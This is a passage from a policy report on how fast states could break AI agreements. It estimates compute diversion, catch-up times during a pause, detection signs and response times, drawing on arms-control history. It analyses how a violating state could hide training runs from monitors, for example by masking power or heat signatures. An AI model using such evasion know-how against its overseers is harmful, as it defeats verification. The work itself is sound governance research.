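Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, a split of about 60 to 40. By the third quarter of 2026, the company's computing bill had reached $9.9 billion, more than in the whole of 2025, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Revenue had grown even faster over the same period, so serving customers may now take a larger share, but the bill is a single total that isn't broken down by use.

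Suppose a state with the 2025 split promises to stop training stronger models, shuts down its research machines, and keeps serving customers. Its serving machines have about two-thirds of the computing power that research used to get. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power. On that assumption, the state could resume research at about 80% of its old pace by diverting every serving machine. This is an upper limit, because some of the machines would be unsuitable, but a ban on training that leaves the serving machines running still leaves a lot of capacity for training.

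A state that still does research openly gains much less from diverting its serving machines. Moving all of them to research would speed up that research by less than 30% and leave the state with no customers.

### From the decision to a finished model

The length of a training run follows from a division, as with centrifuges:

**Training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed achieved)**

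An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Denain and Wu assume that developers get between 15% and 35% of peak speed in the main stage of training, and less in reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks. Suppose the new model needs 10²⁷ operations, a round number chosen for illustration, and the state diverts a million H100s. Training takes 39 days at 30% of peak speed and 77 days at 15%. With only 100,000 chips, it takes nearly 13 months even at 30%. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

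But the final run is a small part of the work. Denain and Wu found that it accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If the same shares hold here, the whole project would occupy the million chips for 6 to 13 months, including 39 days for the final run.

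A state that already knows what works can skip many of the experiments. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If the agreement allows small training runs, a state may also be able to do the experiments before violating it.

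A state without suitable data centres has to build them first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest completed construction took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site, which draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take 12 months. It recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving an agreement to limit AI, so that the members can stay ahead of an outsider that has just bought enough chips and is starting to build. The notice would help less against a member in case C, whose buildings are already standing.

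| What the state already has | Work left | Likely breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable data centres and a tested training method | Final run | 1–3 months |
| Suitable data centres but no tested method | Experiments and final run | 6–13 months |
| Chips but no suitable buildings | Construction, then one of the above | 4–12 months longer |

The first two rows assume the hypothetical training run and a million chips, so readers should substitute their own figures. The months in the last row apply only if construction starts after the decision, but a state can build a civilian data centre well before then.

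### A secret advance during a pause

An analyst can ask how long a country that is behind would need to catch up with one that has stopped, instead of timing one training run. The question matters for proposals such as Plan A. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends this plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Gan examines whether such an agreement could hold if either side might secretly resume work.

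In the model, capability is an index that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The follower starts six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has already developed:

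d*F*ʙ/d*t* = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · φ(*F*ʙ)/φ(0) + δ · (*F* − *F*ʙ)

*F* is the leader's capability and *F*ʙ is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research. Its basic speed is *a*, it grows at the rate γ as the follower adds chips, and the ratio of φ values measures how much research speeds up as models improve. The number of chips doubles every six months, but research capacity grows with its square root and so doubles only once a year. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ (about 10.6%) of the gap each month.

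At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must close the rest of the gap through its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it was six months behind.

If both countries stop and the follower complies for a year before it cheats, the gap in capability hasn't changed, but the follower has four times as many chips and draws level in 8.61 months. After two years of compliance, it has 16 times as many and needs 5.74 months.

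Gan's test of whether a response comes in time amounts to checking that the warning margin is positive, where the breakout time is how long the follower needs to catch up and the response is the leader's restart. If detection takes ten months, the leader has two months to spare when the follower breaches the pause at the start. If the follower breaches it after a year of compliance, the leader finds out only after the follower has overtaken it.

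The 12 months at the start, the six-month lag and the 18 months at full speed are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project and describes as judgements. The rate of diffusion is set so that the model reproduces these numbers. The growth in chips and the square root are also assumptions. The results, 8.61 and 5.74 months, are only as reliable as these inputs.

Some of the inputs look reasonable. Finke cites an American lead over China of about seven months. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth in a year, about the rate at which OpenAI's computing power grew in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of computing power only tripled in 2025, so a six-month doubling time may be somewhat too short for a follower that adds chips at the average rate. The strength of diffusion is the least well-supported input, because nobody has measured it directly.

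### How long the agreement could hold

Gan then asks when both governments would choose to keep the agreement. On an invented scale, each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint before paying for monitoring, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer. If a government cheats and its rival catches it in time, it ends up in the open race. With these values, a 32% chance of getting caught makes cheating no better than complying.

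Monitoring costs money, and neither government will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At the assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to find a violation in about 18 months on average. Monitoring at that rate takes 6.89 months, the critical window, to reach a 32% chance of finding a violation. If the follower can catch up faster than that, monitoring strong enough to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and Gan concludes that both countries could willingly cooperate until then.

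The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
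| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

A pause can be "supportable" in the model without giving reliable warning of cheating. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters cheating takes 31 months on average to find a violation, while the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The average warning margin is therefore minus 19 months, even if the leader can restart at once. The agreement holds in the model because a one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough to deter the follower. If the follower cheats anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. A government that wants to be reasonably sure of a warning would need far more monitoring, and its date would come earlier.

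Gan acknowledges that the national values have little support and that no evidence guides two of the most important ones. The model also assumes that the leader is defeated as soon as it is overtaken. In the same simulation, a leader that noticed nothing and waited out a 36-month pause would still reach the end of the index first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Twelve months is the right deadline only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as use it in a war.

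### Why the time shrinks while both sides comply

While its limits applied, the Iran deal kept breakout time steady by capping both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. A pause like Gan's caps model capability, which corresponds roughly to the level of enrichment, but lets the number of chips keep doubling. The equivalent would have been for Iran to keep its uranium at 3.67% while quadrupling its centrifuges every year.

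The time needed for a single training run falls even faster. If the state's stock of chips quadruples each year and it still wants the same model, the 39-day run takes about ten days after one year and two and a half days after two. Gan's catch-up time falls more slowly because diffusion doesn't depend on chips and research speeds up only with the square root of their number.

A declaration that a data centre serves civilian customers can stay true and still give less warning every year. An estimate for case C therefore needs a date and has to be redone as the number of chips grows.

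### Plan A and the "dry tinder"

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the plan would work. The two countries would locate nearly all AI chips, move them to licensed data centres, and let each other audit those centres. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

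Plan A restrains software but lets computing power grow. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique published by the research organisation Forethought in July 2026, compared this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable structures. The danger is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next.

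Forethought bases its calculation on the plan's own figures, in which computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases by 2033 would therefore make an explosion 25 times faster (5 × 5) than without the growth, and four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

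Under Gan's square-root relationship, the same growth in computing power makes research 10 times faster by 2033, which cuts the year to about five weeks, and 100 times faster by 2040, which cuts it to less than four days. Even this milder calculation leaves governments very little time. However, nobody has seen either relationship hold over a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, and a step that needs people or physical experiments might slow research well before then.

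Software also accumulates under the plan. Companies have to publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

Plan A acknowledges this problem. One co-author has written that the extra computing power could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown at all if the agreement collapsed. Plan A still favours the extra computing power because it lets developers choose safer methods that need more of it, and because chips are easier to guard than algorithms. As a safeguard, it proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side's machines are near the rival and easy to destroy if the agreement fails.

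Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the data centres, and the chip factories and robots that could replace them, because doing so would wreck much of the economy. It might not help the injured side win the race either, since the violator could copy its weights elsewhere first, and even a few days' hesitation could be too long.

Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly, mainly because adding chips later is easier than getting rid of them. Forethought is unsure which course is safer overall. A freeze would remove what shortens the time in Gan's model, but better software would then shorten it instead.

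### Hidden chips

A state that breaks the agreement openly can seize the monitored data centres and divert their computing power to a stronger model. A state that wants to stay hidden, as in a nuclear "sneak-out", can use only the chips that inspectors don't know about.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A predicts that the two governments will trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In the branch of the scenario where China runs such a project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half go to AI research.

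A decade is surprisingly long, given that open developers in the same scenario are only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins. The paper attributes the delay to a lack of chips. The hidden project has one 200th of the computing power that the whole world was using for research, so by Gan's square-root rule it would work about 14 times more slowly, which fits the estimate of a decade well. But the world's 100 million research chips belong to many developers who repeat much of each other's work. Compared with a single developer with 10 million chips, the hidden project would be only four or five times slower and would need four or five years. It would also benefit from outside research. One author estimates that about 38% of all capability progress would leak to hidden projects if companies had to publish their research.

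Catching up with a halted leader is easier than reaching superintelligence. If the follower in Gan's equation has only 1% of its usual research computing power, its own research runs at a tenth of the normal speed, but its catch-up time rises only from 12 months to about 25, because diffusion in the equation doesn't depend on chips. That is hard to believe for so small a project, since methods are of little use without machines to run them on. The true catch-up time is probably longer, but the result is still a reason not to apply the decade to every kind of breakout.

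The authors worry more about an open collapse. In their personal judgement, the agreement has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and one of them puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes it at about 20%.

### Running more copies instead of training

Finke assumes an agreement that limits the computing power used to train a model, and acknowledges that better data and algorithms would still bring progress. Such a limit also does not restrict inference, so a state could comply with it fully and still use its diverted machines to run more copies of a finished model, or to let each copy work for longer.

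Running many copies of a model can produce capability that one copy doesn't have, as Anthropic's thousand or so runs on OpenBSD did. An attacker with more machines can search more software at once and repeat attempts that fail.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. One per cent of that memory could run roughly 330,000 to 1.7 million agents, and their owner could give them a new task within hours.

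Training also involves inference. Inference produces the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and developers use finished models to write training data for new ones. A state could produce that data on machines that officially serve customers, before it breaks any limit on training, which would leave less work to do after the decision to divert computing power.

More copies can't fully replace a better model. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely managed to exploit the Firefox flaws, even in several hundred attempts. If the declared model is already almost good enough, the state can skip training, and the breakout time in case C falls from months to hours. Otherwise the state still has to train the stronger model, which gives its rival at least the length of the training run to notice.

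## What a rival would notice, and whether it could act in time

Breakout times in the three cases run from minutes to more than a year. They are shortest for a coding model turned against computer networks (case A). They are longest for an armed force putting its first AI model on its secure networks (case B) and for a state that still has experiments to do before it can train a stronger model (case C). An analyst has to subtract detection time and response time from these figures, but both are harder to estimate because there is hardly any experience to draw on.

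### What changes when a state redirects a civilian system

The things a rival can most easily observe stay the same when a general-purpose AI is repurposed. An assistant switched from drafting tax letters to drafting strike plans uses the same weights and chips, and the building draws about as much power as before. The new instructions and scaffolding are text and code, which only the people running the system can see.

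*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to watch another state without its consent: satellite and infrared images, power consumption, customs records, financial records and insiders. It counts a warning as early if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

Most of these methods are good for finding data centres. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large hall of chips that looks like something else, although an owner can put the hall underground or pump the heat into a lake. Customs records can show a surge in chip imports, unless the owner uses older chips or makes its own. But a rival learns little this way about a hall the state has already declared, because the rival needs to know what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI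 Governance* that outsiders cannot reliably learn the details of another state's computations, though they can learn the broad shape of its activities from its investments in chips and power.

Power consumption is the partial exception. Wasil and colleagues think that someone who could measure the energy reaching a data centre could estimate roughly how many operations it performs, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. In case C, a diverted data centre might also show a flatter load, because customers' demand rises and falls over the day while a training run continues through the night. An operator who expected a rival to look for this could fill the quiet hours with other work before the diversion.

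A declaration of civilian use can help a rival detect diversion in case C. If the state has named the hospitals and companies its data centres serve, the rival can find out whether they still get the service, because a state that diverts most of its chips to training has to turn customers away. This check fails in cases A and B, where the redirected model needs so few chips that no customer would notice.

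The times below are rough judgements.

| Possible sign | Who could see it | How soon | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower service or tighter limits for customers (C) | Customers | Hours to days | An outage or a rush of demand |
| A flatter power load (C) | Anyone with grid data or a meter on site | Days to weeks | Permitted training |
| More attacks on networks (A) | The rival's network defenders | Hours to months, plus time to identify the attacker | Criminals or another state |
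| Military staff with accounts on the system (B) | Insiders and spies | Weeks to months | Office work |
| New military contracts and tenders (B) | Anyone who reads procurement records | Months | A purchase that never leads to a working system |
| New secrecy rules, or researchers who stop publishing (all) | Colleagues and intelligence agencies | Weeks to months | Protection of trade secrets |
| Construction of data centres (C) | Satellite operators | Weeks, and months before completion | Growing demand |

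Every sign has an innocent explanation, which in a growing industry will usually be the right one. A rival that reacted to each slow week at a cloud company would raise frequent false alarms. Waiting for several signs would give it better evidence, but it could then act only after the slowest of them appeared.

The Chinese cases suggest how long public evidence can take to emerge. Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the Llama model that Chinese military researchers adapted, about five months after those researchers published their paper on it. Spies might have learned of it sooner, but an armed force that published nothing could keep such a project out of public view for much longer.

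### Weapons that differ only in their software

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, raise the same difficulty. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a treaty that would ban such weapons but permit remotely controlled ones. Some permitted weapons might find, track and rank targets by themselves, then wait for a person to give the signal. Converting one to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to verify that the software had no such option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive.

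*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can be as small as a checkbox on a screen. The two may look identical, so inspectors couldn't tell them apart by counting or measuring them. No state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons, and a state that did could change the software back within minutes of the inspection. Essentially the same objection applies to declarations of civilian use, except that here the inspector may be standing next to the machine and still be unable to tell whether its use is civilian.

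As a remedy, Gubrud and Altmann proposed keeping a record of each attack. The operator's console saves what the operator saw and commanded, perhaps with video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the state keeps this record. A sealed device whose design is public, which they call a "glass box", computes a short code called a hash from the record and stores it with the time. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about tactics. A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fired, which must be after the command. If someone suspects that a weapon acted on its own, the state hands over the record and inspectors check it against the hash.

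This could work quite well for investigating a suspicious attack, but it gives no warning of the first attack. It also covers only weapons that the state has registered and fitted with boxes. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. Even a perfect record would not show how much thought went into the command, since an officer who approved every suggestion within a second would leave the same record as a careful one. Gubrud and Altmann try to address this by requiring that commanders have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Any promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, such as the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, would have the same problem.

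Gubrud and Altmann relied on records, but they also argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state could hardly hide. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* adds that national intelligence should be able to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat.

American officials had used similar reasoning about missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up their intermediate-range land-based missiles. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director admitted that the Soviets might hide a few. But he said they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing, and that the missiles would have little military value otherwise.

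The argument is convincing for anything that must be flown, driven or detonated before its owner can trust it. It is much weaker for case A, because the AI Security Institute rehearsed an attack on a hardened network twelve times in four days, entirely on its own computers. In case B, a headquarters practising with a new planning assistant would look to a rival like any headquarters holding an exercise. Fielding a model takes work, as the replacement of Claude showed, but most of that work happens indoors, where it is harder for a rival to see.

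### The risk of showing too much

A rival could learn more if the state let it look inside. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse. In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. In each round, secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then knows about it. If it doesn't succeed, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. An agreement can deter secret arming if

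δ · [λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δ · λ · G − *k*

*S* is the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the other state is if it arms successfully than if it is punished, and *k* is what the attempt costs. δ makes later rewards worth a little less than present ones. The left side is the reward a state that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

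Coe and Vaynman conclude that the faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch. If the weapon resembles civilian goods, the rival also detects less with the same amount of monitoring. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because warships are large and distinctive.

Closer inspection makes the inspected state more vulnerable, because an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore identify a minimum level of openness, below which the rival can't trust the agreement, and a maximum, above which the rival could do better by exploiting what it has learned. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

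Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

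They also compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a state could do it at almost any military base, so inspectors would have to see far more. Case C resembles the production ban, since training a strong model takes a large hall of chips. Case B is more like the weapons ban, and inspectors would have to enter the headquarters where officers plan wars.

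One of their results challenges the idea that an agreement needs a warning margin. If monitoring could be perfect and revealed nothing beyond compliance, an agreement would be possible however fast one side could arm and however slowly the other responded. The slow side would face the same fast rival without an agreement, so the agreement leaves it no worse off. This holds as long as the slow side keeps the defences it would have had without the agreement. A government that accepts a declaration of civilian use and then spends less on network security does depend on the warning.

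### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI makes this trade-off worse. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Neither has to stop training, but each gets a warning of what the other is training. This is weaker than a limit but easier to accept.

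The records a rival needs to check compliance would also reveal other information. An analyst could use a series of reports on chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of outages to judge how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can also store the data and analyse them again in five years with a much better model. Better analysis can therefore leave the two governments further from a deal. The monitored state has to allow for it and releases less, so the rival is less certain and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite the remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

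Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept, and technical experts can't make that decision for them. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed the inspections.

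Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the equipment collected and passed on. He acknowledges that it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. He also bases his argument for the loop on history and logic, and nobody has observed the loop in AI negotiations, though the Iraqi case shows that at least part of it can happen.

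Daley says that if inspectors find a forbidden training run only after the state has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". Other states can still shut down or bomb an enrichment plant that inspectors discover late, because it is in one place, but nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy of a model. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

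### How quickly inspectors could find a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other, each of which could catch what another missed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage.

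The technical methods could probably detect a violation fastest, since they would collect data while the chips were running. But they are also the least ready, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade them until research and equipment improve substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Case A could involve a dozen people in an existing hacking unit, probably all loyal.

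Scale matters even more. Baker and colleagues address the use of thousands of chips for several months and deliberately leave smaller users alone. Case C is in or near that range, but Case A is far below it. Running a thousand chips for two months would cost about $3.6 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the hardened test network cost $168. No system designed to detect computing use on the scale of millions of dollars would detect a use that small.

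Harack and colleagues assess what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort. They think rules about computations in data centres are unverifiable today but could become verifiable. They assume fairly difficult conditions, including that states can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They rate verification of AI in weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years. So the outlook for verification is best for case C and poor for the military end of case B.

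An average detection time can be misleading, because inspectors often take longer than the average. Suppose, as Gan does in his model of a pause in AI development, that a violation is equally likely to come to light in any month. To have a 90% chance of finding it before a deadline, inspectors need an average detection time of no more than 43% of the time available. In case C, the shortest training run takes 39 days. If the rival needs 30 of those days to respond, inspectors have nine days, so their average detection time can be no more than about four days.

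To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation within the 12 months that Gan's follower needs to catch up, inspectors must detect violations in about five months on average. At the price Gan assumes, that much monitoring costs nearly three and a half times what either country gains from the agreement.

### After detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection alone would not deter a violator, which must also fear consequences that outweigh its gains. In 1961 he asked what happens once a state knows that another has violated an agreement. He examined the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

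Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, describes Iklé's pessimism about most responses to a violation. Iklé thought world opinion achieved little because "memory is so short". He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Military measures that only restored the earlier situation gave a violator good odds, since it would win if nobody caught it and would otherwise be back where it started. Iklé therefore wanted governments to be visibly ready to go beyond restoration, which meant accepting higher military spending and a more dangerous competition.

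A leader that restarts its own training after catching the follower cheating, as in Gan's model, is taking a restorative measure. The threat to restart deters the follower only if it is credible. Gan reran his example with the risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

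Governments have also found it hard to convince others of their accusations. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and that later American claims about a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan met with doubt. Some governments prefer arguing about evidence to acting on it. An accusation about AI would be even harder to prove, because the accuser might have nothing to show except a model that everyone already knew about and a source it couldn't name.

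During the Cold War, American officials judged verification by whether it left time to respond. The CIA's *SALT II*, on the 1979 treaty limiting strategic weapons, said the United States had to be able to detect a secret attempt to deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers, as well as smaller trends that showed an intention to abandon the limits. It dismissed the idea of catching every technical breach. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment for START, a later treaty on the same weapons, which distinguished collecting information from judging how much the cheating mattered and from having "timely countermeasures". The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) describes the purpose of verification in much the same way.

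Under New START, the United States already had much of what it would need to respond to Russian cheating. According to a government report quoted in The Washington Times (2010), it would keep the ability to load large numbers of extra warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers, so it would not have to manufacture weapons before responding.

This standard suited missiles because a few extra ones made little difference to arsenals of thousands, and building enough to matter took years. An AI violation may need no such build-up, so a rival could easily see no sign of it until the capability is complete.

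### What works in hours, weeks and months

Within hours, a government can disconnect its most important networks, change passwords, put its forces on alert and call the other side, perhaps through an incident channel like the one the United States and China have agreed on. It can order its own cloud companies to cut off the violator's accounts. These steps limit the damage of a first attack, but most are hard to keep up, since a ministry can't stay offline for long. A violator could wait until they end.

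Over weeks, a rival can repair software flaws, move mobile radars and launchers, and change the routines that a planning model would have learned from. It can also restart its own training run, if it has kept the chips and staff ready. Even a one-month delay in restarting reduces how long Gan's pause can last from 18.9 months to 14.8.

Imposing sanctions, bringing a case to the Security Council or assembling a coalition of allies takes months. Fielding a comparable planning system also takes months. It took American forces two to five months even when they only had to replace one model with another. Building new data centres takes four months to a year. Tighter controls on chip exports would slow the violator's next model but would not affect the one it already has. Daley suggests milder penalties that governments can agree on beforehand, such as extra inspections or the suspension of access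 to each other's markets. Governments could decide on these faster, but they probably would not stop a state that expected to win a war.

A rival government willing to start a war could also bomb the data centres within hours. That may stop a training run in progress, but not the use of a finished model with copies elsewhere.

### The margin in each case

The low estimates combine a well-prepared violator with a slow rival. The high estimates assume the opposite. All figures are in days.

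| Case | Breakout | Detection | Response | Margin | Sources and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0 | 1 | 30 | −31 | The model has the skill and the state doesn't rehearse. The rival notices when the attack succeeds, after 15 hours at the median in the AI Security Institute's tests. Repairs take a month (assumed). |
| A, high | 7 | 1 | 1 | +5 | The state rehearses on a network it already has. An insider reports this at once, and the rival can isolate its networks in a day (both assumed). |
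| B, low | 1 | 150 | 150 | −299 | The armed forces have software designed for swapping models. Detection takes as long as the public report on ChatBIT. The rival fields a similar system at the slow end of the estimate for Maven. |
| B, high | 180 | 30 | 7 | +143 | The armed forces start with no AI on secure networks and waive their own rules. The rival has good spies and only needs to move its forces (both assumed). |
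| C, low | 39 | 39 | 60 | −60 | The state has a tested method and a million H100 chips. The rival learns of the model when it is finished (assumed) and needs two months to restart, the longest delay Gan tries. |
| C, high | 390 | 30 | 30 | +330 | The state still has to do its experiments. Inspectors check reliable records every month, which they cannot do yet, and a restart takes one month, as in Gan's shorter delay. |

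The margin in Case A could be several months if the state had to build a practice network first. The table leaves those months out because building such a network breaks no promise, so the rival would have no violation to detect. Case B would gain another year if the state followed its normal certification rules, but a government planning a surprise is unlikely to follow them.

The low estimates would stay negative even if the rival noticed everything immediately: −30 days in case A, −149 in case B and −21 in case C. Faster detection therefore does little for a rival that cannot respond quickly. In case C, a rival that detected the run within a week and restarted within a month would have two days to spare. In case A, the range is so narrow and so close to zero that a prudent government would defend its networks as if it would get no warning.

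The range in case B is wide mostly because it depends on whether the armed forces already run software into which they can put a new model. An outsider may be able to find this out, so an analyst with a month for the whole estimate should probably spend most of it on that question.

### Common errors in estimating the margin

People often mistake the time the fastest step takes for the time all of repurposing takes. The six hours of the toxic-molecule experiment, for example, were only computing time. Giving an AI office assistant new instructions takes minutes, but an armed force with no approved network for it is still months from using it. People who want to reassure others make the same mistake with the slowest step, quoting the 18 months that certification can take as if no government would ever waive it.

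Another error is to count warning time from the wrong day. If a training run takes 39 days and a response takes 30, the rival has nine days to spare only if it notices the run on the first day. If it notices on day 20, it will finish responding 11 days after the model is ready. A similar mistake can occur with lawful preparation. A state that has spent two years connecting its planning software to an older model may appear to field the new one in a day. An analyst who starts counting on that day will miss the two years in which a rival could have seen the work and drawn conclusions from it.

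The most dangerous error is to treat a short breakout time as evidence that a state is about to break out. The State Department avoided this error when Iran's estimated breakout time fell. But in 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction, and Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had the necessary scientists and a history of concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies. Every country with a good general-purpose model now has the capacity for case A, and almost none of its rivals could prove that it has not used that capacity.

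## Measures that could lengthen the warning

Faster detection alone can't make the low estimates of the warning margin positive, so governments that want any warning of a well-prepared violator have to slow the breakout or respond faster. Most proposals for slowing breakout work only in case C, where a state diverts data centres to train a stronger model. The gains in the table are judgements.

| Measure | Term it changes | Gain in case A (network attacks) | Gain in case B (military planning) | Gain in case C (a stronger model) |
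|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous subjects out of training | Repurposing latency | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Limiting the links between chips | Breakout and detection time | None | None | Weeks, perhaps more |
| Guarantees built into the chips | Breakout and detection time | Little | Little | Weeks to years, once the hardware exists |
| Limits set by a target breakout time, with deletion of weights | Breakout time | Weeks to months, if no copy survives | Little | Months to years |
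| Disclosing capabilities | Start of the response | Months | Little | Weeks |
| Defences, sabotage and crisis channels | Response time | Weeks | Days to weeks | Weeks |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering is the AI counterpart of denaturing. The developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training, so the model doesn't learn that subject. An owner who wanted to misuse the model would first have to train it on the subject, which would lengthen repurposing latency.

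In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. They flagged 8 to 9% of the documents using a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format of a test of weapons-related biology, and their performance in other subjects did not measurably decline.

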